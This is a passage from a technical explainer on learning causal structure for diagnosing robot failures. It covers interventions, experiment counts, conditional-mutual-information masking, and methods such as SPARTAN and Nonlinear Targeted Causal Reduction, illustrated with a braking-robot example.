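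A less careful engineer might assume that the chance of hard braking stayed between 40% and 60%. The ranges would then be 0.31–0.46 for hard braking and 0.20–0.30 for soft braking. These ranges no longer overlap, and they put the two actions in the wrong order. Nothing in the log contradicts the assumption, so the engineer would have to read the controller's code or toss the coin to discover that it was false.

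## How do interventions reveal which variables affect which?

Deciding by coin toss whether to brake shows how braking affects overruns. Engineers explaining a failure usually want to know about other links too, such as whether a heavy load lengthens the skid, or whether a warning light contributes to crashes or only comes on before them. In a causal graph, each link is an arrow from one variable to another. Interventions can show which arrows exist, but any single intervention gives information about only some of them.

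### What an intervention removes

An intervention on a variable disconnects it from its usual causes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) explain in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that if an experimenter randomises a variable, anything that still varies with it must therefore be downstream of it, but the experiment also hides what normally influences that variable. The coin-toss runs, for example, contain no trace of the friction sensor's influence on the controller.

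*Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) distinguishes hard interventions, which remove all the usual influences on a variable, from soft ones, which change the variable but leave those influences in place. For the robot's braking, the three cases are:

usual: braking = f₂(floor, U₂)

hard: braking = result of the coin toss

soft: braking = f₂(floor, U₂) + extra force

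Sometimes only a soft intervention is possible. For example, a doctor can alter one cause of a patient's blood pressure but cannot remove all the others.

Soft interventions also have an advantage when an experimenter changes several variables at once, because hard interventions can then mask one another, as *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) points out. If an engineer fixes both the braking and the wheel speed, the braking can no longer act through the wheel speed. But soft interventions are less useful for measuring effects, according to *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021), because the usual causes of the changed variable remain as confounders. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot adds extra braking force to what its controller chose. The hardest stops will still happen mostly on wet floors, so the engineer should compare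 runs by how the coin landed rather than by how hard the robot braked.

### Interventions that engineers can make

The robot's action is the easiest variable to randomise, since doing so may take only a few lines of code. Yang and colleagues list randomised exploration among the remedies for a policy that used unrecorded information. In the model that da Costa Cunha and colleagues use, randomising the action stops a hidden condition from affecting it, but the condition can still affect the reward and the next state.

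Changing physical conditions takes more work. A technician can wet the floor, load the robot with weights or fit a worn brake pad. These changes often have unintended effects. Water on the floor, for example, also changes the reflections that reach the camera. *SCOUT* (2026) presents a method for soft interventions with unknown targets. The method estimates both the causal graph and the variables that each experiment changed.

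A simulator allows far more interventions than a real robot, because an engineer can reset it to any moment, give any variable any value and run it again without risking damage.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt and colleagues work out how many experiments an investigator needs when starting with no knowledge of the graph. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, and that the data reveal every dependence between variables.

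If an experimenter randomises only one of two variables, the data show whether it directly affects the other. If neither is randomised, the data show whether one directly affects the other, but may not show which. Randomising both gives no information about the pair. To find out whether and in which direction two variables are connected, the experimenter therefore needs either to randomise each in a separate experiment, or to randomise one in one experiment and neither in another.

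Two experiments are enough for the braking robot with the friction sensor. Randomising the braking shows that both the braking and the floor affect overruns, but it doesn't show whether the floor normally affects the braking. Randomising the floor shows that the floor does affect the braking.

With N variables (more than two) and one randomised at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no strategy can use fewer. If the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough. For example, eight variables can be labelled with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each pair there is an experiment that randomises only one of them. Variable 111 is randomised in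 all three, so they can't show whether other variables affect it. A fourth experiment, which randomises nothing, provides the missing observations.

Eight variables thus take four rounds instead of seven. If the experimenter can randomise at most k variables at once, with k less than half of N, the number is:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)

For eight variables, two at a time, this comes to five.

These counts are best read as a lower limit on the work. A single "experiment" may take thousands of runs, and Eberhardt and colleagues note that the results do not cover samples that mix systems with different graphs. A fleet in which half the robots are wired differently would be such a sample. For systems with hidden common causes, they offer only a conjecture: N experiments when intervening on one variable at a time, or 2 log₂(N) when intervening on many at once. *Experimental Indistinguishability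 of Causal Structures* constructs a harder case, in which two models give the same results in every possible experiment on three variables x, y and z, and differ only when the experimenter also intervenes on two further variables.

### What the order of events settles

The counts also assume no prior knowledge about the graph. But a robot's log has timestamps, and later events cannot cause earlier ones. If we draw every variable twice, once for the current step and once for the next, an arrow between the two steps can only point forward. Feedback loops also disappear. The robot's speed affects its next braking command, which affects its speed after that, and no arrow returns to its starting point. We still have to find out which forward arrows exist.

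Timestamps can't show which of two variables changed first if both changed within the same step. If a log has one entry per second, a wheel may lock and the robot may start to skid between two entries. The data then fit equally well whether the lock caused the skid or the skid caused the lock. Kori and Russo describe this as the usual limit of learning from observational data: even without hidden confounders, the data narrow the graph only to a Markov equivalence class, a group of graphs that imply the same independences. Faster logging may separate the two events. Otherwise, someone has to intervene on one of them.

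*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated world that shows how much a causal graph can leave out when its arrows run only from one time step to the next. The world contains ten coloured objects, and each action gives one of them a new colour. In one version the objects form a chain, so recolouring the first changes the second, which changes the third, and so on, all within a single step. The second object's new colour depends on the first object's new colour, but the log's previous entry holds only the old one. The correct graph between steps therefore has no arrow from one object's colour to another's, and the action appears to change all of them directly.

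The interventions can still reveal the missing links. Recolouring the fourth object changes the fifth to the tenth but not the first three, which shows the order of the chain.

### Finding arrows by masking inputs

Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Dynamics Learning, finds the arrows between steps while it trains a world model. It works as follows:

1. Record many transitions, each consisting of the current variables, the action and the next values.
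2. For each variable, train a network to predict its next value from the action and all the current variables.
3. Predict the same value again with one input masked.
4. On transitions held back from training, measure how much worse the masked prediction is.
5. Draw an arrow from that input if the loss exceeds a threshold, ε.

The measure in step 4 is the conditional mutual information (CMI), the amount of information that one input adds to all the others. For the arrow from variable i to the next value of variable j, it is:

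CMI = average of log [ p(next j | action, all current variables) / p(next j | action, all current variables except i) ]

If variable i adds no information, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. To test for an arrow from the action, the method masks the action instead of variable i.

Suppose the braking robot's log records the floor, and a coin chooses the braking. To test the arrow from the floor to overruns, we compare predictions made with and without the floor. For the softly braked runs, with natural logarithms, this gives:

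| Outcome | Share of runs | Probability, floor known | Probability, floor masked | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, overrun | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Wet, stopped | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 |
| Dry, overrun | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 |
| Dry, stopped | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

Knowing the floor makes some individual predictions worse, such as the prediction of an overrun on a dry floor, but the weighted average is positive, at 0.086. For hard braking the average is 0.063, so the overall conditional mutual information (CMI) is about 0.075.

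Wang and colleagues train one network per predicted variable, rather than one for every pair of variables, which would be impractical. The coloured-object world has 30 variables, so it would need about 900 networks. Each network first turns every input into a list of 64 or 128 numbers, called a feature. It then keeps the largest number at each position across all the features and predicts from the result. To mask an input, they set every number in its feature to minus infinity, so it is never the largest. During training, they alternate between masking nothing and masking one randomly chosen input, so the network learns to predict in both conditions. They also train it to predict from only the inputs that currently have arrows to the predicted variable, because the finished world model will use only those.

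Choosing the threshold takes care. Wang and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.02 during training. In the example above, braking has a CMI of only 0.015, so with a threshold of 0.02 the method would find no arrow from braking to overruns, even though soft braking causes 15 more overruns per hundred runs. When Wang and colleagues scored the finished graphs, they picked the threshold that gave the best match to the true graph, which an engineer with a real robot doesn't have.

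Rare conditions are also easy to miss, because the CMI is an average over all transitions. If only 1% of floors were wet, the floor's CMI would fall from 0.075 to about 0.003, even though a wet floor would still triple or quadruple the risk of an overrun. This is a serious weakness for investigating failures, since many happen in rare conditions. Investigators can address it by making those conditions common, for example by wetting half the floors.

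### Why the test works, and when it doesn't

The theorem behind the method concerns a variable i that still helps to predict the next value of j once we know the action and every other current variable. Under five assumptions, i must then be a direct cause of j. The assumptions are:

- The log contains the full state, and earlier states add nothing to a prediction made from the current state and the action (the Markov property).
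- Every variable's next value depends on its own current value.
- No arrows run within a step or backwards in time.
- Given the current state and the action, the next values of different variables are independent of each other.
- The data satisfy faithfulness and its converse, the causal Markov condition, under which variables with no open path between them in the graph are independent.

Conditioning on all the other current variables is necessary even when the actions are random. Say that rain a minute ago made the floor wet and turned on the robot's wipers. The wipers are then correlated with the overrun that the wet floor will cause, although they have no effect on it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) shows that such false links can arise from the history of the run under any policy, including a random one. If the log records whether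 the floor is wet, including that variable in the prediction removes the false link, because the wipers then add no information.

Wang and colleagues prove from the Markov property that there are no hidden confounders between state variables, so they do not need to assume this separately. Suppose something unrecorded affected variable i now and variable j at the next step. Older values of i would then also help to predict j, because they would show how much of i's current value came from its own past and how much from the hidden influence. That would contradict the Markov property. Engineers can check a real log in the same way, since the recorded state is missing something if older readings improve the predictions.

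But the check does not cover hidden influences on the action. Bareinboim and colleagues show that data can have the Markov property whether someone set the actions or only observed them, so the engineer can't tell which happened from the property alone. The engineer has to know how the robot chose its actions, or randomise them.

The assumptions fail in some ordinary situations. If a log records the floor's moisture in two units, masking either reading does not make the prediction worse, because the other supplies the same information. The method would then miss the floor's influence completely. Wang and colleagues therefore require a state without redundant variables. Their example of redundancy is a robot arm that reports both its joint angles and the position of its hand. They also warn that the independence assumption may not hold for images. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State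 Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which builds on their method, keeps that assumption.

Yu and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for a similar test: under independence and faithfulness, an arrow exists if and only if the test finds a dependence. They also prove that the arrows do not depend on which policy collected the data, as long as the data remain faithful to the graph. The controller that always brakes hard on wet floors and softly on dry ones violates this condition. Masking either the floor or the braking loses no information, because each can be inferred from the other. The test would therefore draw neither arrow, although both affect overruns.

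Limited variation caused a similar gap in one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent had to train as many marines as it could in 15 minutes. More workers bring in more money, but the method found no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely trying to build more workers.

In another of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm handled a loose cube on a table that also held two cubes it could not move. The learned graphs included only some of the arrows from these two cubes to the arm, because the arm seldom touched them. To collect better data, Wang and colleagues rewarded the agent for finding transitions that the full network predicted better than the current causal graph did, since these suggest a missing arrow. Rewarding it for any large prediction error worked less well, because the agent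 kept moving the loose cube, whose motion was hard to predict, and neglected the other two.

An arrow in these graphs means that one variable can affect another in at least one situation. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that an object depends on the robot's hand only while the hand is holding it. The graph therefore shows the possible causes of a failure, but not which of them contributed in a particular run.

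### A warning light that does nothing

Suppose a warning light above the line is on for 90% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones, and has no effect on how the robot stops. Half the floors are wet, so among the runs with the light on, 90% are on wet floors. With soft braking, the overrun rates are:

P(overrun | soft, light on) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

P(overrun | soft, light off) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

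If someone instead switches the light on or off by hand, regardless of whether the floor is wet, half the floors are wet under either setting. The rate is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 whether the light is on or off.

Tossing a coin for the braking does not expose the false link. The coin removes the floor's influence on the braking, but the floor still affects both the light and the overruns. The rates remain 0.56 and 0.24 for soft braking, and for hard braking they are 0.37 with the light on and 0.13 with it off. Applying the masking test to these coin-toss runs gives the following CMI values:

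| Masked input | Log includes the floor | Log omits the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.028 | – |
| Light | 0 | 0.047 |
| Braking | 0.015 | 0.014 |

The light correctly scores zero when the log includes the floor, but scores more than three times as high as the braking when the log omits it. An engineer who read those latter scores as a causal graph might replace the light and leave the brakes alone, which would not prevent any overruns. Randomising a robot's actions shows what the actions do, but does not by itself establish how the variables in the environment affect each other.

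Recording the floor would solve the problem here, but only because the engineer already suspects it. Switching the light by hand works even if the engineer doesn't know what the hidden condition is. With 1,000 softly braked runs for each light setting, the difference between the two overrun rates would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is precise enough to rule out an effect close to the apparent 0.32.

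The experimenter must also decide what the robot's policy does during the test. Suppose the policy sees the light and brakes hard whenever it is on. In the log, 37% of runs with the light on end in an overrun, compared with 24% of those with it off. If someone switches the light by hand and leaves the policy running, the rates become 25% with the light on and 40% with it off. Turning the light on now makes overruns less likely, but only because the policy brakes in response. Holding the braking fixed would remove this effect, so an engineer studying how the policy uses the light would need to leave the policy in control.

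In a simulator, an engineer can randomise the action and every current variable at once, independently of one another. Because time order already fixes the direction of the arrows between steps, this single experiment tests all of them. It works even with hidden conditions, because they can't influence a randomised variable. It gives no information about arrows within the current step, because it randomises the variables at both ends of those arrows. A simulator contains only the links that its programmers built in or that it learned from data. If it leaves out the effect of damp air on the brakes, no simulated experiment will reveal that effect, and the engineer would have to test it on the real robot.

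## How well do model-based agents learn causal structure in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, because their programmers know the true causal graph and can check a learned graph against it. With a real robot, researchers usually report that predictions became more accurate or that the agent earned more reward, but neither result shows that the learned causal links are correct. An engineer who relies on an incorrect link when diagnosing a failure may replace a part that was working.

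### Graphs over known variables

A standard world model is dense, meaning it predicts each variable from the action and all the current variables. It can therefore pick up coincidences in its training data and fail when they no longer hold. Wang and colleagues' masking method, Causal Dynamics Learning, predicts each variable only from the inputs with an arrow to it in the learned graph. They report that in two simulated environments, both the model and the policies trained with it generalised well to states missing from the training data. They also compared the learned graphs with the true ones, but they used the true graphs to choose the threshold.

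The graph also shows which variables an agent can ignore. Causal Dynamics Learning keeps the variables that the action can change, directly or indirectly, and those it can't change that alter its effect. For the braking robot, it would keep the speed and the floor's condition and drop the time on a wall clock. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* argues that this keeps everything the agent can control, when many tasks require controlling only a few variables. An investigator still has reason to keep the larger set. If the reward covers only stopping before the line, a task-specific model may leave out whatever made the robot scrape a wall.

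Yu and colleagues use a learned graph to explain an agent's actions. Earlier explanatory models of this kind needed an expert to supply the graph and worked only with a finite set of actions. Yu and colleagues learn the graph from data and trace "causal chains" from an action to its long-term effects:

1. Test which variables and actions affect each variable's next value.
2. Train a network for each variable that gives every one of its causes a weight, depending on the action.
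3. For the action taken at each step, drop the causes whose weight is below a threshold.
4. Take the next few steps from the log, or simulate the most likely ones with the model and the policy.
5. Join the graphs of successive steps and highlight every path from the starting state to the reward in question.

In the first step of the chain, they also remove all arrows into variables that the action being explained can't affect.

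The weight of cause i is

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(score))

where the sum covers all the state variables among the causes, and the action itself gets the remaining weight. Suppose that, when the robot brakes, the floor has a score of 2 and the load a score of −2. Their weights are then 0.87 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the floor and drop the load. This is a rough filter. The network multiplies each weight by a learned vector, so a cause with a small weight can still have a sizeable effect.

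In a simulated moon landing, the causal chain ran from the engines to the craft's velocities, then to its tilt and its distance from the target, which both affect the reward. In the StarCraft II task, the agent earns reward only for marines. A causal chain explained that it also built supply depots because it needs them to build barracks, which produce marines.

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an environment with deliberately misleading correlations. Their method correctly recovered 99.3% of the dependencies under each action, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for every action and 90.0% when using the weights without a causal graph. In StarCraft, using the weights alone produced chains in which the number of supply depots increased on its own over time.

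The graphs were still incomplete. In the moon-landing task, the method found no causes for whether the craft had come to rest. Yu and colleagues explain that the policy gave too few opportunities to discover these causes, but they also conclude that coming to rest is not important to the policy. That doesn't follow, because too little data can leave an arrow out of the graph even when the policy depends heavily on the variable.

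Agents trained with the causal model earned about as much reward as agents trained with dense models in four tasks, so the explanations came with little loss of performance. But because the rewards were similar, we can't use reward to check whether the causal model's sparse graph is correct.

### Graphs that change with contact

A single graph for all situations works poorly when objects move. In a busy warehouse, almost any object could bump into any other, so the graph would contain nearly every possible arrow. A local graph contains only the arrows that are active in the current state. Two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table have no arrow between them, but gain one when they are about to collide. Local graphs are more useful to an investigator, who wants to know what could have affected the robot at the moment it failed.

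*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) learns local graphs with a transformer, a network in which each object's representation draws on the others through weighted connections. An ordinary transformer can put some weight on irrelevant objects without predicting any worse, so its weights are an unreliable guide to causes. SPARTAN instead switches each connection fully on or off depending on the current state, and training penalises the connections that are on.

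Counting the connections in each layer separately would miss indirect influence. If a cart affects a box in the first layer and the box affects a robot in the second, information from the cart reaches the robot although no layer connects the two. SPARTAN therefore counts paths through the whole network. For two layers, the counts are:

paths = (A₂ + I) × (A₁ + I)

A₁ and A₂ are matrices that show which connections in each layer are on (1) or off (0), and the identity matrix I represents each object keeping its own information. If an entry in the result is zero, the first object can't influence the prediction for the second. Training minimises the number of paths while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected model.

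Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of the game Pong, on a two-dimensional physics simulator called CREATE, and on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset. They measured errors in the graph by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that would have to change to turn the learned graph into the true one:

| Environment | Model | Prediction error | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
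| Pong | SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 |
| Pong | Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 |
| Pong | One fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 |
| CREATE | SPARTAN | 246.6 | 1.17 |
| CREATE | Ordinary transformer | 265.5 | 6.29 |
| CREATE | One fixed graph | 277.4 | 8.77 |
| Traffic | SPARTAN | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Traffic | Ordinary transformer | 0.51 | 10.6 |

SPARTAN's graphs were much closer to the true graph than the ordinary transformer's in both simulators, even though Lei and colleagues chose the transformer's threshold to match the true graph as closely as possible. The traffic result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true graph there. The comparison instead uses human judgements of which vehicles mattered, which Lei and colleagues call subjective.

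SPARTAN also received information that a real robot might not have. In the two simulators, it was given the true outlines of the objects, and its training data included environments with altered dynamics, such as different gravity. Each example was labeled with its environment, but not with the objects that the alteration affected. Lei and colleagues do not claim to know when such data would determine the local graphs uniquely.

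*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FIOC-WM, which also learns contact-dependent graphs but starts from images. It separates each object's fixed properties c, such as colour or mass, from its changing ones d, such as position or speed. Leaving out noise, its equation for object i is:

next dᵢ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, action) + Σ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

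The first term is what the object would do without the others. The sum adds the effects of the objects j interacting with it at that moment.

In Sprites-World, a simple environment of coloured shapes, FIOC-WM's graphs matched the true graphs more closely than graphs based on attention weights did, including for new combinations of objects. For the simulated robots, the evidence covers only prediction and task success. On Libero, a set of household manipulation tasks, FIOC-WM's image-prediction error was 0.027, compared with 0.035 for the best competing model. In a simulated kitchen, its error was slightly higher than that model's, at 0.038 compared with 0.035.

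Replacing the learned graph with one that connected every object to every other reduced success on Libero from 81% to 63%, so restricting the connections helped the agent. The learned connections were not necessarily the true ones, because a sparse graph with several wrong arrows might have helped too.

### Learning the variables from images

An agent that sees through a camera must extract variables from pixels before it can connect them in a causal graph. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) add a layer to existing world models that recodes their internal representations as factors connected by a causal graph. They attached it to eight world models and tested each in four simulated domains: three bodies moving under gravity, flat shapes, cubes, and a simplified "chemistry" environment.

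The main test changed a variable in a recorded moment, such as one body's position or speed, and simulated what would happen next. The model then had to rank the correct outcome first among a set of candidates. In the gravity domain, adding the layer raised one model's success rate from 11% to 41%. Across all 32 combinations of model and domain, the rate rose in 21, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one. In the chemistry domain, one model's rate fell from 53% to 36%.

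Models that improved on the altered cases sometimes got worse at ordinary prediction. For another model in the chemistry domain, success on altered cases rose from 13% to 27%, but success at predicting the next step of unaltered runs fell from 99.5% to 16%. An engineer could not rely on that model to reproduce the original failure or a changed version of it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the causal graph. In one gravity experiment, the original model scored 11.5% and the full system scored 31%. A version with the new training procedure but without the causal layer scored about 28%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the training procedure. With the causal layer, the same base model scored only 15% in the main comparison, which also suggests that training settings matter a lot.

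When the simulator's true state was available, Ding and colleagues used it during training to tie the learned factors to physical quantities. Without this supervision, ordinary prediction success in the gravity domain fell from 91% to 9%. Their proof that the data determine the graph also assumes that the factors can reproduce the true state exactly. This limits the method's value for real robots, since an engineer with accurate measurements of every state variable could learn a graph over those variables directly.

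In the gravity domain, the learned strengths of influence had a similar overall pattern to those implied by the equations of motion, though the check did not require each entry to match. This comparison tests the graph more directly than a prediction score does, but it doesn't show how many individual arrows were right.

### What a goal-directed policy leaves out of its data

Whether a model can recover the true variables without state labels depends partly on how the robot moved while collecting its data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains an encoder, a network that turns images into a short list of numbers. The encoder must give similar outputs for related images, such as nearby video frames. Across all images, its outputs must also follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every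 direction, which prevents it from giving every image the same output.

The encoder with the best training score provably recovers the true variables, up to a rotation, if those variables are independent and Gaussian and change at the same rate. Within the class of environments the proof covers, no other distribution gives this guarantee.

The proof rests on the fact that distorting a variable makes it harder to predict from one image to the next. Let ρ be the correlation between a true variable's values in two related images. Klindt and colleagues split an encoder output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. The correlation between the output's values in the two images is then:

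w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted output has a correlation of 0.9. An output that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Training the encoder to give similar outputs for the two images therefore favours the undistorted variable.

Klindt and colleagues tested this on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained one encoder on joint angles drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They trained others on 10,000 episodes in which a reinforcement-learning policy controlled the arm, with different gaps between the paired frames. They then measured how closely each encoder's output matched a linear function of the true angles, using R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

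The Gaussian samples gave an R² of up to 0.95, while the policy's data never gave more than 0.50. Reading each joint angle from the encoder's output worked somewhat better, scoring about 0.8 for both of the arm's joints at the best gap, eight frames. But with consecutive frames, the first joint scored 0.71 and the second −0.03, so a linear readout of that encoder would have missed the second joint.

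A policy that pursues a goal spends most of its time in a small fraction of the possible states. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk with equal spread in all directions. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of pursuing a goal, because the policy's data broke several assumptions at once: the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. The experiment also used only one simple arm and one training method.

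If this holds more widely, it is a serious problem for models trained on deployment data, because a robot doing its job produces this kind of narrow record. Suppose the braking robot almost always approaches the line at the same speed. An encoder trained on its camera images might barely represent speed at all. If the robot then overruns after coming down a ramp too fast, a causal graph built on the encoder's outputs couldn't include the cause. Engineers can look for such gaps by checking whether the outputs predict independent sensor readings on both ordinary and unusual runs.

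Replacing the policy with random motor commands may not solve the problem. Training the FIOC-WM world model on random actions instead of those of pre-trained policies lowered success on Libero from 81% to 64%, and on new combinations of object properties from 70% to 48%. This is probably because an arm moving at random seldom touches anything, so the data contain few interactions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that revealing causal relationships thoroughly requires wide coverage of the possible states. For a robot arm, this may require a policy that deliberately seeks contact with many objects in many positions.

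Even perfect recovery by this method would leave the causal graph unknown. Because of the possible rotation, each encoder output may mix both joint angles, so masking one output could remove part of the information about each joint. Kori and Russo note more generally that the method doesn't by itself specify the causal variables, the mechanisms or the targets of interventions.

### Separating an action's effect from the environment's own change

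When a robot slows down less than expected, its brake may be weak or the floor may be sloping. A model that predicts only the next speed combines the two influences. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, split each prediction into two stages, first the state immediately after the action and then the change that follows without further action.

The difficulty is that many different splits predict the same next state. Suppose braking immediately reduces the robot's speed v by b, and rolling resistance then removes a tenth of what is left:

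next speed = 0.9 × (v − b)

The true intermediate speed is v − b. But a model could instead use 0.9 × (v − b) as its intermediate speed and have the second stage change nothing. It would still predict every next speed correctly, but it would wrongly attribute the rolling resistance to the brake.

Liang and colleagues resolve this with a "zero action" that has no immediate effect. If the robot doesn't brake, b is 0 and the intermediate speed must equal v. The second stage must therefore multiply by 0.9, which rules out the wrong version. Once the second stage is known, the model can calculate the intermediate speed from the next speed when the robot does brake.

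This requires zero-action data that cover the relevant states. Different intermediate states must also lead to different next states. If the robot hits a wall and stops whatever its speed, nobody can infer that speed from the next state.

Liang and colleagues tested the two stages on a simulated oscillator, where they knew the true intermediate state but did not use it in training. Without zero actions in the data, the mean squared error for the intermediate state was 4.043. It fell to 0.379 when 10% of the actions were zero, and to 0.0109 at 40%. The error for the next state stayed between 0.00021 and 0.00025. This is good evidence that zero actions helped recover the true split, although the reported results come from a single training run.

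On five standard simulated robots, including a cheetah and a humanoid, the researchers measured only the reward, not whether the intermediate states were correct. The full method earned the highest or competitive rewards on all five, but it also included a separate change to policy training. In these tasks, the researchers replaced 10% of the actions with zero actions. At that proportion, the oscillator's intermediate error was about 35 times higher than at 40%.

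Liang and colleagues describe the problem they address as confounding. In their example, a car accelerates early in its route and brakes near its destination, so a model might link acceleration with small changes in position simply because of where the car usually accelerates. But the car's position is in the data, so the problem is a lack of support, as in the brake-light example, rather than hidden confounding.

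### How a wrong graph can predict well

Accurate predictions are weak evidence of correct causal structure. In the oscillator experiment, the next-state error was almost the same whether the intermediate state was badly wrong or nearly right. In SPARTAN's traffic results, the ordinary transformer predicted slightly better than SPARTAN, but the transformer's graph was further from the human judgements.

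A wrong causal graph can also predict well when two variables carry the same information. If the braking robot's warning light were on in every wet run and off in every dry one, a model that used the light would predict the logged overruns as well as one that used the floor's wetness. Its predictions would be wrong only when someone switched the light by hand.

Preferring the graph with fewer arrows doesn't settle which graph is right either, because using only the light takes one arrow and so does using only the floor. Prediction accuracy can even favour extra arrows, since Yu and colleagues prove that allowing a denser graph makes their model's predictions more accurate.

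When the true graph is known, researchers can calculate precision, the share of learned arrows that are real, and recall, the share of real arrows that the method learned. Suppose a system has 10 real arrows, and a method learns 12 arrows, 8 of which are real. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The structural Hamming distance is 6, because four arrows are extra and two are missing.

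Precision and recall are more informative than a single accuracy score. The method in the example classifies 94 of the 100 possible arrows correctly, but a graph with no arrows would score 90%. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues' 99.3% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the possible dependencies were real. Low precision leads investigators to repair harmless parts, whereas low recall may leave the true cause off their list of possible causes.

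These scores depend on the threshold for drawing an arrow, so a fair test would set the threshold in one group of environments and score the graphs in another.

Held-out interventions can test a model when nobody knows the full causal graph. The experimenter changes a variable in a way that did not occur in the training data, then compares the model's prediction with what happens. Ding and colleagues test predictions this way using altered simulations, though picking the right outcome from a set of candidates is easier than predicting how far a robot will skid.

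It is just as important to test a model by changing things that should not affect its predictions. Lei and colleagues removed objects that, according to the true graph, did not affect the prediction, so the error of a model that ignored them would not have changed. In CREATE, removing these objects changed the ordinary transformer's prediction error by 138% and the fixed-graph model's by 74%, while SPARTAN's changed less than either.

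A successful test supports only the arrows it exercises. A model that correctly predicts the effect of a heavier load may still be wrong about the warning light. Engineers with a real robot can't test every arrow, but they can test the ones their diagnosis depends on. If a learned model attributes the overruns to the floor, they can run the robot on wet and dry floors with the same braking and check whether the difference in overruns matches the model's prediction.

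## What can be learned by perturbing a trained policy?

Once training ends, a policy's network stops changing, and engineers can run it as often as they like. They can learn a good deal about its failures by altering its actions, surroundings or instructions and measuring what happens, without looking inside the network. Altering the network's internal activations is a separate kind of experiment.

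### Adding random shifts to the actions

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider et al., 2026) presents Nonlinear Targeted Causal Reduction, a method for explaining why a policy tends to earn a high or low reward. The method runs the policy many times and adds a small random shift to each action before it takes effect. These shifts are soft interventions, because the policy still chooses the actions and reacts to their results.

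The method then compresses all the states and actions of a run into a single number Z, the summary cause. It learns two maps. One, called τ, calculates Z from the states and actions of a run. The other, ω, calculates how much a given set of shifts changes Z. Together they form a very small causal model:

Z = noise + ω(shifts)

total reward = α × Z + noise

Here α is the strength of Z's effect on the reward.

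Suppose the braking robot brakes in two stages, with forces b₁ and b₂, and its reward is the distance in centimetres left before the line. Each unit of force adds 20 cm in the first stage and 10 cm in the second. The policy also compensates, braking half a unit less in the second stage for each extra unit in the first. With shifts δ₁ and δ₂ and α = 1, the correct maps are:

τ = 20b₁ + 10b₂

ω = 15δ₁ + 10δ₂

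The maps differ because the policy reacts. An extra unit of force in the first stage adds 20 cm directly, but the policy then brakes half a unit less, which subtracts 5 cm.

Unshifted runs might not reveal this mistake, because if the policy always compensated exactly, the formula 15b₁ plus a constant would predict the distance just as well. Adding force only in the second stage exposes it, because the distance changes while b₁ stays the same.

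Training adjusts both maps to minimise a consistency loss:

loss = average over shifts of KL(full system's distribution of Z and reward ‖ small model's distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. In practice, Kekić and colleagues compare only the averages, spreads and correlations of the two distributions. They also add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve, because a flexible τ could otherwise lower the loss by giving it several artificial peaks.

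An earlier version of the method, from *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, uses linear maps, with one weight for each variable at each time step. It can show that a larger angle at step 40 goes with more reward, but not that a medium angle is best. The nonlinear version replaces each weight with a curve and adds up the curves. Engineers can plot the curves as a heat map that shows which values go with high or low reward at each time step.

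### When only one summary fits

Kekić and colleagues prove that at most one summary matches the full system exactly under every possible shift, apart from versions that are rescaled or have a constant added. The proof assumes additive noise: each variable equals some function of the other variables plus a noise term. A worn brake that delivers a random fraction of the commanded force would violate this, because its noise multiplies the force. The noise in the states and actions must also be independent of the noise in the rewards, which rules out a hidden confounder between them. Finally, Z must affect the reward, and the noise distribution must meet a technical requirement, which a bell curve satisfies.

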